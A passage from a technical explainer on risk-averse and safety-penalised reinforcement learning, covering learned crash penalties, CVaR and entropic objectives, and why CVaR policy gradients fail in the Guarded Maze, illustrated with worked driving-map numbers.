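2. It keeps a record of the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far.
3. Whenever it enters an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with minus the difference between the two.

The harder it is for the agent to avoid failure, the larger the penalty becomes. Suppose the highest value is 1, and from the worst state the agent fails with probability q whatever it does and otherwise gets a return of zero. If the penalty is F, the lowest value is −qF, so the penalty rises until it equals the gap between the two values, F = 1 + qF, which gives F = 1 / (1 − q). The penalty settles at 2 when q = 0.5 and at 10 when q = 0.9. If failure is certain from some state, the penalty grows without limit.

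On the driving map, the square next to the goal has a value of 299. If the lowest estimate is around zero, the penalty is about 300, so the car takes the detour. But at that penalty, the break-even probability is still about 8 per cent. On a milder map, where the shortcut crashed on 1.4 per cent of trips, the same rule would send the car through the hazard belt, unless its early estimates had fallen thousands of points below zero. The rule has no settings to tune, but it does not guarantee the lowest possible failure rate.

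### Lava and hazards

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the method in the Lava Gridworld, where an agent starts next to lava and has to reach a goal. They compared the learned penalty with fixed unsafe rewards between −5 and 0. Agents trained with small penalties ended their episodes early by entering the lava, while those trained with large penalties took longer to learn. The learned penalty was a reasonable compromise between the two.

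They also varied the slip probability, the chance that a random move replaces the chosen one, from 0 to 0.5. With no slips, a fairly small penalty was enough to avoid the lava consistently. As slips became more common, the agent learned a larger penalty and switched from the short path to a longer one further from the lava. The failure rate still rose. No penalty could have prevented this, because an agent that starts beside lava can slip into it on its first move.

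In PointGoal1-Hard, a larger test, a simulated robot has to cross an area with hazards to reach a goal. Touching a hazard ends the episode, and failing to reach the goal within 1,000 steps also counts as a failure. Nangue Tasse and colleagues added their penalty to TRPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and compared it with plain TRPO and two constrained methods designed to keep the expected number of hits within a limit. One of these, TRPO-Lagrangian, uses a Lagrange multiplier, which is in effect a penalty that the algorithm learns.

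With the limit set to zero collisions, both constrained methods behaved much like plain TRPO. They got high returns on short trajectories that were very likely to end in a collision. The learned penalty cut the failure rate sharply, and the robot still learned to reach the goal. The robot's return was lower because the task rewards it for moving towards the goal, and a path around the hazards brings less of that reward.

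In a second comparison, the constrained methods had a budget of 25 hits, a common setting for this kind of task. An episode that ends at the first hit cannot reach 25, so this comparison is weak evidence and the result with a zero budget is better.

The advantage shrank when the researchers restored the original task, in which the robot can drive through a hazard and carry on. The penalised agent still had fewer violations than the others, but it struggled to collect reward while avoiding the hazards. The theory covers only unsafe states that end the episode, so it does not apply to this task.

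### What an over-large penalty costs

In theory, a penalty can be too small, but in a deterministic task it cannot be too large. During training it can be, because an agent that is still learning fails and incurs the penalty.

Large penalties make average returns noisy. Suppose the car is choosing between two safe routes that differ by five steps, and exploratory moves wreck it on 1 per cent of trips on either one. At F = 80, the returns on one route have a standard deviation of about 33 points, so averaging about 40 trips gives a standard error of about 5 points. At F = 10,000, the standard deviation is about 1,020, and the same accuracy takes more than 40,000 trips. Although the larger penalty makes the dangerous route easier to recognise, the car needs far more trips to learn which safe route is better.

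An agent may also learn to stay still. At F = 10,000, an untrained car that crashes on half its attempts loses more than 4,900 points per trip on average, even if it reaches the goal by the shortcut on the other half. Standing still for 500 steps loses only 500 points. If the car learns to stand still early in training, it will not practise the driving that would have made it safe. At F = 80, attempting the trip is better than standing still from the start of training.

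Thomas and colleagues measured part of this drawback by fixing C at several values. Higher values led to substantially fewer failures, but the robots' rewards rose more slowly. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, since very large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerical problems.

Methods that adjust how strongly they push for safety during training have the same difficulty. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that when the aim is zero violations, existing algorithms either break the constraint or become safe but perform extremely poorly at the task. Some of them alternate between reducing violations and increasing reward. If violations are frequent or hard to remove, these algorithms use nearly all their updates to reduce them, and the agent barely learns its task.

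### Choosing a penalty in practice

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies the argument from H* to offline learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded data. The paper uses it to calculate a ceiling for the estimated value of unsafe actions, low enough that every safe action ranks above them. The same ceiling applies to actions unlike any in the data, because an offline agent cannot try them to find out whether its estimates are too high.

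Other work changes when the penalty applies. Yang, Wang and colleagues argue that a Lagrange multiplier reacts only after the agent has broken its constraint, so behaviour can swing back and forth across the limit. Their method, Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization, starts to penalise the agent before it reaches the limit. Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earliest state from which failure is unavoidable, which has a similar effect because the penalty comes closer to the decision that caused the failure.

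Designers can also end the episode at the first violation. *MOPA*, a method that learns from stored experience, treats the task as an early-terminated MDP and states that this MDP has the same optimal value function as the constrained problem. But ending the episode alone is not always enough. On the driving map, a crash already ends the trip, and the car still takes the shortcut at F = 40.

Any finite penalty still leaves some level of risk acceptable. At F = 80, the car avoids a shortcut with a 13.5 per cent chance of a crash on each trip, but would take one of the same length with a 10 per cent chance. The penalty would have to be about 44,700 for the car to avoid every shortcut of that length with a crash risk of one in a thousand or more. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues require the probability of catastrophic failure to be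 exactly zero, which they note amounts to an infinite penalty.

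## Objectives that weigh bad outcomes more heavily

A penalty changes the rewards, but the agent still maximises average return. A risk-averse objective instead gives bad returns more weight when the agent ranks return distributions, without changing the rewards. On the larger driving map, the shortcut returns 209 on 86.5 per cent of trips and about −84.5 on the rest, while the detour always returns 164.

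### Worst case and mean minus variance

The most cautious objective ranks policies by their lowest possible return. Löhr and colleagues credit the rule to the statistician Abraham Wald's 1950 work. The shortcut's lowest return is about −90, from a crash in the last hazardous cell, so the detour ranks higher. It would still rank higher if the shortcut crashed only once in a million trips, because the ranking doesn't depend on how likely each return is.

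Ignoring probabilities can also make the car crash more often. Suppose the detour had a one-in-a-million chance of a crash after 130 steps. Its lowest return would be −170, and a car that maximises its worst-case return would switch to the shortcut and crash on 13.5 per cent of its trips.

A less extreme objective subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

score = E[G] − k · Var[G]

Harry Markowitz made this trade-off between mean and variance a standard way to choose share portfolios in the 1950s. The shortcut's returns have a variance of about 10,060, and the detour's have none. The shortcut's mean return is only 5.4 points higher, so the detour scores higher once k, the weight on variance, exceeds about 0.0005.

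Penalizing variance penalizes unusually good outcomes as well as bad ones. If k = 0.001 and the detour gains a one-in-ten chance of a 2,000-point bonus, its mean rises by 200 but its variance rises by 360,000, so its score falls from 164 to 4. The car would turn down a detour that is never worse than the original and sometimes far better.

*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine measures of spread as penalties during training. Those based on variance made the policy updates unstable. Gini deviation, half the average gap between two independent returns, was among the most consistent at producing cautious policies that still earned high returns. The mean return minus the Gini deviation equals the average return from the worse of two independent trips, which is about 135 for the shortcut. A bonus can never lower this value.

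### Entropic risk and CVaR

Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, date risk-sensitive planning to the 1970s, and in particular to a 1972 paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson. Howard and Matheson gave the decision-maker an exponential utility, −e^(−θG), which falls ever more steeply as returns get worse. Entropic risk converts the expected utility back into points. It is the guaranteed return that the agent values equally to the gamble:

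entropic risk = −(1/θ) ln E[e^(−θG)]

The entropic risk of the detour is 164 at any θ. For the shortcut it is 168.9 at θ = 0.0001, 164 at θ = 0.001 and 86 at θ = 0.01, so the detour has the higher value when θ is above about 0.001. An agent with that θ would give up 5 points to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses 100 points, which is a modest degree of caution. When θ is small, entropic risk is close to the mean minus θ/2 times the variance, so this threshold is about twice the one for k.

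Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of returns. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. Value-at-risk is the return at the edge of that worst fraction. It is a poor guide by itself because it can miss rare crashes. The shortcut's value-at-risk at level 0.2 is 209, the same as if the car never crashed.

Banking regulators have adopted CVaR, and its use in machine learning owes much to a formula that R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published in 2000:

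CVaR_α(G) = max over z of { z − E[(z − G)⁺] / α }

Here (z − G)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls short of a target z, or zero if it doesn't. The best z is the value-at-risk, which for the shortcut is 209 at any α above 0.135. A crash falls 293.5 points short of that, so the mean shortfall is 0.135 × 293.5 = 39.6, and the CVaR is 209 − 39.6/α. The detour's CVaR is 164 at every α. The detour therefore has the higher CVaR when 39.6/α is more than 45, or α is below about 0.88, so a car that ignores only the best 12 per cent of its trips already avoids the hazard belt.

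Such mild aversion is enough because the shortcut leads by only 5.4 points on average, while a crash scores nearly 294 points less than a success. On the smaller map, the shortcut's lead is 6.4 points out of 20.4, and α has to fall to about 0.64 before the detour becomes the better choice.

The entropic threshold on the smaller map is about 0.031, thirty times the threshold on the larger one, partly because the rewards are smaller. Multiplying every reward by ten divides the θ (or k) needed for the same choice by ten but doesn't change the α needed, so α is easier to reuse across tasks.

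### CVaR as pessimism about the odds

CVaR can also be read as an ordinary average under distorted probabilities. Imagine an adversary who may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. The adversary makes the bad outcomes as likely as this limit allows, and the resulting mean is exactly the CVaR:

CVaR_α(G) = min over ξ of E[ξG], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

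At α = 0.5 the adversary can double the shortcut's crash probability to 27 per cent. The mean is then 0.73 × 209 − 0.27 × 84.5, or about 130, which matches the formula above. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, call this factor of 1/α a perturbation budget. The detour keeps its value of 164 because it has no chance of a crash for the adversary to increase.

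The break-even crash probability on this map is about 15.3 per cent. A CVaR car takes the shortcut only if the crash probability p divided by α is below that figure, so α scales the risk it will accept. At α = 0.1, it accepts a crash probability of up to 1.5 per cent. For shortcuts that crash on fewer than one trip in ten, this car makes the same choice as a risk-neutral car with a crash penalty of about 2,700 instead of 40.

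### What caution costs

On the larger map, the risk-averse car earns 5.4 fewer points per trip, which works out to about 40 points for each crash it avoids. This is a pure loss for a fleet owner who replaces wrecked cars and whose rewards already include the full cost of a wreck. Caution is worthwhile if the rewards understate that cost or if a wreck prevents any further trips.

The parameter of each objective sets how much average return the agent will give up. Keeping the three returns at 209, −84.5 and 164 and varying only the crash probability gives the highest risk at which each objective still favours the shortcut:

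| Objective | Setting | Highest crash probability accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | none | 15.3% |
| Mean minus variance | k = 0.001 | 12.2% |
| Mean minus variance | k = 0.01 | 4.0% |
| Entropic risk | θ = 0.001 | 13.5% |
| Entropic risk | θ = 0.01 | 3.2% |
| CVaR | α = 0.5 | 7.7% |
| CVaR | α = 0.1 | 1.5% |
| Worst case | none | 0% |

A designer who picks α = 0.1 because it sounds moderate may get more caution than intended. The shortcut's CVaR at that level is about −86, so the car would accept a detour of up to 385 steps to avoid the shortcut. A detour that long would lose about 255 points per trip, or nearly 1,900 for each crash avoided.

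The objectives also differ in how they treat very rare disasters. Suppose a crash lost 1,000 points and happened once in a million trips. CVaR at α = 0.1 would lower the shortcut's score by about a hundredth of a point, since the adversary can raise the crash probability to at most one in 100,000. Entropic risk at θ = 0.01 would lower it by about 2 points, because its weights grow exponentially with the size of the loss. CVaR at a level such as 0.1 therefore protects weakly against catastrophes much rarer than one in ten.

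Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, measured the effect of α in a simulated grid. A robot lost 1 point per step and 10 for entering a crater, and its moves sometimes went astray. As α fell from 1 to 0.01, the robot entered fewer craters. When α was between 0.5 and 0.6, it began to prefer a longer, safer route over the corridor it had used before. A designer who adjusted α on either side of that point to make the robot slightly safer would see little change in its route.

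### When risk unfolds over several steps

A car that chooses its route once, at the start, needs only the two return distributions. Most agents choose again after every move, and standard algorithms must be able to value a state without knowing what came before it. Expected return and entropic risk both allow this. Entropic risk does so because e^(−θ(past + future)) is the product of a past factor and a future factor, and the past factor is the same for every available action. With discounting, θ must be multiplied by γ at each step. Liang and Luo (2022), in *Bridging Distributional And Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning With Provable Regret Bounds*, use what they call the independence property of entropic risk to update whole return distributions one step at a time.

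CVaR does not split in this way, so it has two versions. Static CVaR applies α once, to the return of the whole episode. Step-by-step CVaR, also called nested or dynamic CVaR, applies α to the outcome of each step, working backwards from the end.

The difference appears if a patch of ice replaces the hazard belt. The car skids on one trip in ten, and one skid in ten ends in a crash, so the crash probability is 1 per cent. The returns are unchanged, and α is 0.1.

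- **Static CVaR:** The adversary can raise the crash probability from 1 to 10 per cent. The shortcut scores about 180, and the car takes it.
- **Step-by-step CVaR:** The worst tenth of skids are crashes, so a skid is worth −84.5. The worst tenth of trips are skids, so the shortcut is also worth −84.5, and the car takes the detour.

The step-by-step rule has turned a 1 per cent chance of a crash into a certainty, because it assumes the worst twice in a row. But it is not always more cautious than static CVaR. On the original map, any of twelve cells can wreck the car. At α = 0.1 the step-by-step adversary can raise the risk in each cell from 1.2 to 12 per cent, which makes the chance of a crash over the whole belt 78 per cent and gives a score of about −20. Static CVaR treats a crash as certain and gives about −86. Lim and Malik's *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*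 also constructs cases where the step-by-step version is too pessimistic and others where it is too optimistic.

A different problem with static CVaR is that an agent that recomputes it partway through can abandon its original plan, even if nothing has happened that the plan did not allow for. Suppose a skidding car can also stop and call a tow truck, for a total return of 50. At the start, the best plan is to cross the ice and drive on after any skid, which scores 180. The detour scores 164, and crossing the ice but calling the truck after a skid scores only 50. But if the car skids and then recomputes its CVaR at α = 0.1, driving on scores −84.5 and calling the truck scores 50, so it calls the truck.

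This is called time inconsistency. The original plan was sound by its own standard, because trips with a skid already make up the worst tenth and driving on after a skid returns 180 on average. To follow the plan, the car would have to raise α from 0.1 to 1 after skidding.

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, compared three ways of handling this in a small grid. An agent starts at the top left. Leaving on the right earns 3 points, leaving on the left costs 2, and falling off the bottom costs 15. Any move can slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often. At α = 0.18, the three agents behaved differently:

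- The agent that committed to its initial plan headed right from every square, even beside the drop.
- The agent that recomputed CVaR at the same α in every square set off to the right, but turned back to quit if it slipped down a row.
- The step-by-step agent quit at once.

All three had the same nominal level of caution, so α means little unless the designer also states which version it applies to. Static CVaR is easier to interpret because it is the average of the worst trips. It is the better choice for an owner who wants a limit on those trips, even though it is harder to compute.

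### Keeping track of the reward so far

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 how to optimise static CVaR exactly. Their method follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula:

1. Fix a target return z.
2. Add a running balance to the state, which records how far the reward so far is above or below the target.
3. Find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall at the end of the episode.
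4. Repeat for other values of z, and keep the one that gives the highest CVaR.

The agent needs to know its balance because the best action can depend on it. With a target of 100, a car that already has 400 points can take the shortcut without risking a shortfall, since it stays above the target even if it crashes. A car with no points would finish about 185 short if it crashed. In the driving experiment, every step costs one point, so Löhr and colleagues' risk-averse planner could use the number of steps taken as its balance.

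The original method provides a learning signal only at the end of the episode. Muni and colleagues also show that, with ordinary bounded value functions, its calculation converges to zero everywhere, which gives the agent no basis for choosing actions. In their version, the reward at each step is the amount by which that step reduces the agent's current shortfall. This keeps the objective exact and makes the calculation converge from any bounded starting point. One run also covers every α, because each α corresponds to a different starting balance. They have tested it only on small problems with a table of values, not with neural networks.

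Before that, many researchers used a different method, which Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015. The agent tracks its current risk level instead of its accumulated reward. The risk level always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to handle than an unbounded total. Several later algorithms used the method, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) found in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the dynamic program for CVaR can give the wrong answer however finely it divides up the risk levels. In their counterexample, an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In state A it can take a gamble that loses 50 points with probability 0.4 and wins 100 otherwise, or a safe action worth 0. In state B it always gets 10 points. At α = 0.5, gambling in state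 A gives a CVaR of −14 and playing safe gives a CVaR of 0. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the program returns 4.

The error is in the order of the choices. A real policy must fix its action in state A before the adversary picks the worst reweighting for that action. In the program, the agent chooses its action after the reweighting, so it can switch between actions in a way no real policy can. It gambles if the adversary makes state A very likely, because that leaves little room to reweight the gamble's outcomes, and it plays safe otherwise.

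Hau and colleagues suggest that the mistake went unnoticed because the method is correct for evaluating a fixed policy and fails only when the program also chooses the actions. Methods that track accumulated reward do not have the problem. Gagne and Dayan, however, followed Chow and colleagues' procedure to compute their committed agent, so its policy in the grid may not be exactly optimal. (The ice example does not depend on the procedure.)

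Godbout and Durand traced the failure further by constructing a problem in which no single policy that tracks the risk level is optimal for every starting α, regardless of the algorithm used. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of caution. This does not contradict Muni and colleagues' single run, because its policies track a balance instead of the risk level.

### Learning the distribution of returns

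All of these objectives need the whole return distribution. Distributional reinforcement learning, the approach of Bellemare and colleagues, estimates this distribution for each action in each state. Lim and Malik use a common version that stores it as a list of quantiles. After each move, the algorithm adds the reward just received to the discounted quantiles of the next action, which gives a set of sample returns. It then adjusts the quantiles of the action it just took to fit those samples. The 10 per cent quantile, for instance, moves down by nine units when a sample is below it and up by one unit when a sample is above it, so it settles where one sample in ten falls below it.

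The number of quantiles limits how accurately the agent can represent rare crashes. With only ten, the shortcut would have one quantile in the mid −80s and nine at 209. The estimated mean would be about 180 instead of 169, and CVaR at α = 0.1 would depend only on the lowest quantile.

An agent that has learned the distribution of returns can take the action with the highest CVaR in each state. This method needs no running balance and only a small change to existing code, and a user can change α after training. But Lim and Malik prove that it does not in general find the best policy for either static or step-by-step CVaR.

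The ice example shows why. Without the tow truck, the agent chooses only once, at the start, and takes the shortcut because its full distribution has a CVaR of 180. With the tow truck available, the agent learns to call it after a skid, because driving on then has a CVaR of −84.5. This makes the worst tenth of the shortcut's distribution 50, so the agent takes the detour, at 164. It misses the plan of taking the shortcut and driving on after a skid, which is still available, needs no memory and has a CVaR of 180. The same rule therefore gives the static answer without the tow truck and the step-by-step answer with it. Lim and Malik's proof uses small decision problems with much the same structure.

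Their remedy uses the running target again. The agent picks its first action by CVaR and sets the target at the value-at-risk of that action's return. After each reward, it updates the target and picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall relative to the target. On the ice, with the correct distributions, the target is 209. After a skid, the expected shortfall is about 29 points for driving on and 159 for the tow truck, so the car drives on as planned.

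Lim and Malik prove that this works if the agent already has the right distributions and there is a unique best policy that depends only on the current state. They leave open whether training always arrives at those distributions, but in their experiments the modified algorithm found policies with a better CVaR than the usual algorithm did.

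## Why risk-averse training can fail: evidence from mazes

An agent may never find the detour during training, even when its objective ranks the detour above the shortcut. An agent learns from episodes it has already run, and risk-averse algorithms often use only the worst of them. Experiments in a small maze have produced agents that avoid the risk but never complete the task.

### The Guarded Maze

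The Guarded Maze of Greenberg and colleagues is a square eight units wide. The agent starts somewhere in the lower left quarter and moves up, down, left or right, with a little random noise in each move. Reaching the target earns 16 points and ends the episode. The agent loses 1 point per step, but only for the first 32 steps, so an agent that never reaches the target loses 32 points.

The short path to the target crosses a guarded zone. A guard is present in 20 per cent of episodes and charges a fee that averages 32 points. The fees follow an exponential distribution, so most are moderate and a few are very large. The agent cannot know in advance whether the guard is there. The expected fee is 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points, while the long path around the zone takes roughly 8 more steps. The short path therefore has the higher mean return.

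On the short path, the worst 5 per cent of returns come from the quarter of guarded trips with the largest fees. These fees average 32 × (1 + ln 4), or about 76 points, and a short trip without a fee returns about 10, so the CVaR at α = 0.05 should be about −66. In the experiment, the risk-neutral agent had a mean return of 4 and a CVaR of −63, while an agent that learned the long path had a mean of 2 and a CVaR of −7.

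The long path thus scores 2 points lower on average but 56 points higher on the worst trips. By the same rough figures, it has the higher CVaR at any α below about 0.8, so even a mildly risk-averse agent should take it.

### Blindness to success

The standard way to train such an agent is the CVaR policy gradient, which Aviv Tamar and colleagues published in 2015. The agent runs a batch of N episodes, and the algorithm finds the cut-off q below which the worst fraction α of returns lie. It then estimates how to change the policy:

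gradient ≈ (1 / αN) × Σᵢ 1[Rᵢ ≤ q] × (Rᵢ − q) × ∇log π(episode i)

Rᵢ is the return of episode i, 1[Rᵢ ≤ q] is 1 for the worst episodes and 0 for the rest, and ∇log π(episode i) is the change that makes the actions in that episode more probable. With N = 400 and α = 0.05, each update uses 20 episodes and discards the other 380. Because Rᵢ − q is never positive for the episodes it uses, the update makes the actions in bad episodes less probable and never directly reinforces a success.

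In the Guarded Maze, training went wrong as follows:

1. At first, about 70 per cent of episodes reached the target by the short path and about 10 per cent by the long path, since the agent was still acting largely at random.
2. Large fees put some of the short trips among the worst 5 per cent, so the agent learned to avoid the guarded zone.
3. After about ten batches, the worst 5 per cent usually consisted entirely of episodes that reached neither the guard nor the target. Each returned exactly −32. The cut-off q was then −32 too, which made every Rᵢ − q zero, and the gradient vanished.
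4. The policy kept changing for a while because the optimiser has momentum, meaning that it carries over part of earlier updates. The share of long trips reached 50 per cent at around the 15th batch, but none of those trips was ever among the worst 5 per cent.

By the 30th batch, as many as 90 per cent of episodes ended with a return of −32. An agent that wanders has a CVaR of −32, which is better than the short path's −63 but much worse than the long path's −7.

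Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success*. They say that a policy has a β-tail barrier if the worst fraction β of its returns are all equal. When β is larger than α, the gradient is zero unless a batch happens to contain unusually few of the identical failures. They prove an upper limit on the probability that this happens at least once in n updates:

P(escape) ≤ n × e^(−2N(β − α)²)

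For a million updates with N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the probability of escape is below one in ten million. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because the share of failures in each batch is closer to its average.

The same thing could happen on the driving map. Suppose that on one trip in ten, an untrained car stands still until it reaches a 500-step limit, for a return of −500. At α = 0.05, the update would normally use only those trips. A crash returns about −85 and a detour 164, so both would be above the cut-off and the car would learn nothing from either.

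The theorem requires exact ties between returns, which are common when rewards take only a few values. If the returns of the failed episodes varied slightly, the agent could learn to avoid the worst of them. But the successful episodes would remain outside the worst 5 per cent, so the update would still not use them.

Learning the full distribution of returns did not solve the problem. Greenberg and colleagues also tested QR-DQN, a distributional version of DQN, in the maze:

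| Training method | Mean return | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Risk-neutral QR-DQN | 3 | −73 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| QR-DQN, choosing actions by CVaR only after training | −32 | −39 |
| QR-DQN, choosing actions by CVaR during training too | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

### Relaxing the risk level and sampling more danger

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk), has two parts. The first, soft risk, changes which episodes the update uses. Training starts at α = 1, where every episode counts, and α falls steadily to its target over the first 80 per cent of training, so early updates include the successful trips.

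An agent trained with soft risk alone took the short path. By the rough figures above, that path scores better under the objective until α falls below about 0.8, some 40 updates into a run of 250. By the time α was low enough to make the agent avoid the guard, it had stopped trying the long path and could not learn it.

The second part is a sampler that makes dangerous conditions more common during training. In the maze, it controls the probability of a guard and the average fee. After each batch, it computes the average guard frequency and fee in the worst episodes and uses them as the settings for the next batch. A fifth of the episodes keep the original settings, so training always includes ordinary conditions. The sampler needs no information about what its settings mean. It raised the fees early in training. Once the agent avoided the guard and fees no longer affected the returns, the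 settings drifted back to their original values.

The sampler also makes better use of data. Greenberg and colleagues prove that drawing episodes only from the worst fraction α would cut the variance of the gradient estimate by a factor of at least 1/α, or 20 at α = 0.05. In practice, the sampler only approximates this sampling distribution.

Without soft risk, the sampler failed in the same way as the ordinary CVaR policy gradient. Two simpler remedies also failed. Starting from a trained risk-neutral policy only encouraged the short path, and larger batches still left the long trips out of the update.

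It is less clear why the combination stays cautious while α is still high. CeSoR oversamples some episodes and gives them less weight in the update to correct for this. Exact weights would cancel the oversampling on average, and early training would again favour the short path. But Greenberg and colleagues limit the weights to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability. This can leave dangerous episodes over-represented, which may explain some of the caution.

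Another test of CeSoR used a driving game in which a car has to follow an erratic leader closely for 30 seconds without hitting it. The leader chooses a new action every 1.5 seconds, each time braking hard with probability 0.002, so about one episode in 25 includes an emergency stop. At α = 0.01, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28 per cent lower than the baselines'. CeSoR kept a greater distance and used the accelerator and brake less often, and so avoided the risk-neutral driver's rare collisions. The ordinary CVaR policy gradient did worse than the risk-neutral driver even on CVaR.

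In a third task, allocating computer servers, the ordinary method learned a useful but wasteful policy that kept eight servers running at all times. CeSoR normally ran five and added more when demand rose, which cut the CVaR cost by a further 17 per cent and the average cost by 33 per cent.

### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

CeSoR needs a simulator whose dangers the designer can adjust. Later methods try to avoid this requirement. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the observation that a cautious agent often needs to behave differently in only a few places. Their policy is a mixture:

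π(a|s) = w(s) × π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) × πₙ(a|s)

Here πₙ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one, and the weight w(s) determines how often the agent uses the adjustable policy in state s. The risk-neutral policy gets the agent to the goal early in training, so fewer episodes end in identical failures. The CVaR policy gradient then trains the adjustable policy and the weight.

The smaller maze is a six-by-six grid with a fixed starting point and a reward of 10 at the goal. Instead of a guard, the short path has a square that gives a random reward with the same mean as an ordinary step and a standard deviation of 30. At α = 0.1, the ordinary CVaR policy gradient was zero for most of training. The mixture learned the long path, and its weight on the adjustable policy was high only near the start, where the two paths separate.

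The researchers gave the mixture the optimal risk-neutral policy for the maze, which weakens this evidence. In more complex tasks, the mixture learned its risk-neutral policy from stored episodes. In one of these, a simulated landing task called Lunar Lander, they added a large random reward for landing on the right. The mixture landed mostly on the left, while Lim and Malik's target-tracking algorithm did not learn a reasonable policy. In the driving game, CeSoR did slightly better than the mixture.

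### Capping good returns

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) uses every episode, but replaces any return G above a cap C with C before maximising the mean. This follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. For a fixed target z, the shortfall (z − G)⁺ equals z − min(G, z), so minimising the expected shortfall is the same as maximising the expected capped return. If C is the value-at-risk of the best CVaR policy, any policy that maximises the capped mean also maximises CVaR.

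On the driving map, the detour always returns 164, so the correct cap is 164. With this cap, a successful shortcut counts as 164 instead of 209, while crashes still count in full. The shortcut's mean falls from 169.4 to about 130. The detour's mean stays at 164, so the detour becomes the better choice.

The correct cap, C, depends on the best policy, which the agent has not yet found. The algorithm therefore moves C towards the value-at-risk of the current policy after each update. It also needs a minimum for C, usually slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. Without this minimum, a batch of identical failures could lower C to the return of those failures. Every return would then count the same, and the gradient would vanish again.

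### Easier and harder mazes

Mead and colleagues made the Guarded Maze harder by removing the 32-point limit on the total penalty for steps. In the original maze, wandering has a better CVaR than the short path, so a risk-averse agent has little reason to settle on the short path. Without the limit, wandering until time runs out loses about 160 points, so an agent can greatly improve its CVaR by learning to take the short path and then get stuck on that policy.

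Each method was trained six times on this version, from different random starting points. Return Capping found the long path in all six runs, and the ordinary CVaR policy gradient never reached the goal. A stronger baseline applies PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, to the worst episodes only. It found the long path in two runs, settled on the short path in one and failed to reach the goal in three.

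The difference in path length matters too. In the grid maze used in some earlier work, the short path takes 9 steps and the long, safe path takes 11, so choosing the safe path lowers the return by only 2 points. Mead and colleagues moved the goal so that the paths took 6 and 14 steps. The PPO baseline still found the long path consistently on this grid, but Return Capping needed about half as many steps of experience.

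Return Capping was very sensitive to the minimum cap in both mazes. The theoretically correct value gave worse results than a much lower one. With a high cap, the short path's extra points still count early in training, and the agent can settle on it before it finds the long path. With a low cap, the length of a successful trip makes no difference at first, so the agent keeps exploring. The proof identifies the best policy for a given cap but does not guarantee that training will reach it.

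Mead and colleagues also made Lunar Lander harder. In the earlier version, the random reward for landing on the right averaged zero, so a cautious agent lost no expected return by landing on the left. They added 70 points to every landing on the right, so the cautious policy now had a lower expected return than the risk-neutral one. The mixture method then converged to the risk-neutral policy. Return Capping learned to land on the left, but its minimum cap came from a risk-neutral policy that took 400,000 extra steps to train.

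### Penalising spread

An agent can also maximise its mean return minus a penalty for spread in returns. The mean uses every episode, so successful trips always contribute to the update. Luo and colleagues compared nine measures of spread in a more symmetric maze, because the original had two openings to the top route and only one to the bottom. That difference alone might lead an exploring agent to favour one route.

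The experiments used four distributions for the random reward, including one with rare outliers. Agents learned the safe path with every risk measure except variance and semi-variance (which counts only returns below the mean). Agents penalized for CVaR deviation, the gap between the mean and the CVaR, learned slightly faster than those trained with the other consistent penalties. The gradient of CVaR deviation includes the same CVaR term that fails when used alone, so adding the mean was enough to make that term useful in this maze.

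Measures that ignored part of the return distribution were less reliable. The inter-quantile range, for example, excludes the most extreme returns at both ends. Agents trained with it learned more slowly when the researchers put outliers in those excluded ends, and the measure was extremely sensitive to the size of the penalty.

This approach changes the objective, so the designer has to choose how much weight to give the penalty. On the driving map, the shortcut's mean is 5.4 points higher than the detour's, and the shortcut's CVaR deviation at α = 0.1 is about 255. A weight above roughly 0.02 therefore makes the detour optimal.

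### Learning from quantiles

The most recent of these methods keeps CVaR as its objective and adds another way to estimate the gradient. CVaR at level α is the average of all the quantiles below α. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, combine the two forms:

objective = (1 − ω) × CVaR_α(G) + ω × average of VaR_β(G) for β between 0 and α

VaR_β (value-at-risk) is the β-quantile of the return. Both terms have the same value, so the weight ω does not affect which policy is best. But unlike CVaR, a quantile allows the algorithm to learn from each step:

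1. A neural network estimates the quantiles of the future return from each state.
2. At the start of an episode, the algorithm picks a level β at random between 0 and α.
3. After each move, it compares the reward and the estimated future return with the β-quantile it had predicted. An action gets more credit if it makes a result below that quantile less likely.
4. It adjusts β to account for the reward received so far, and repeats the comparison at the next step.

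Every step of every episode now contributes to the update, including those from successful trips.

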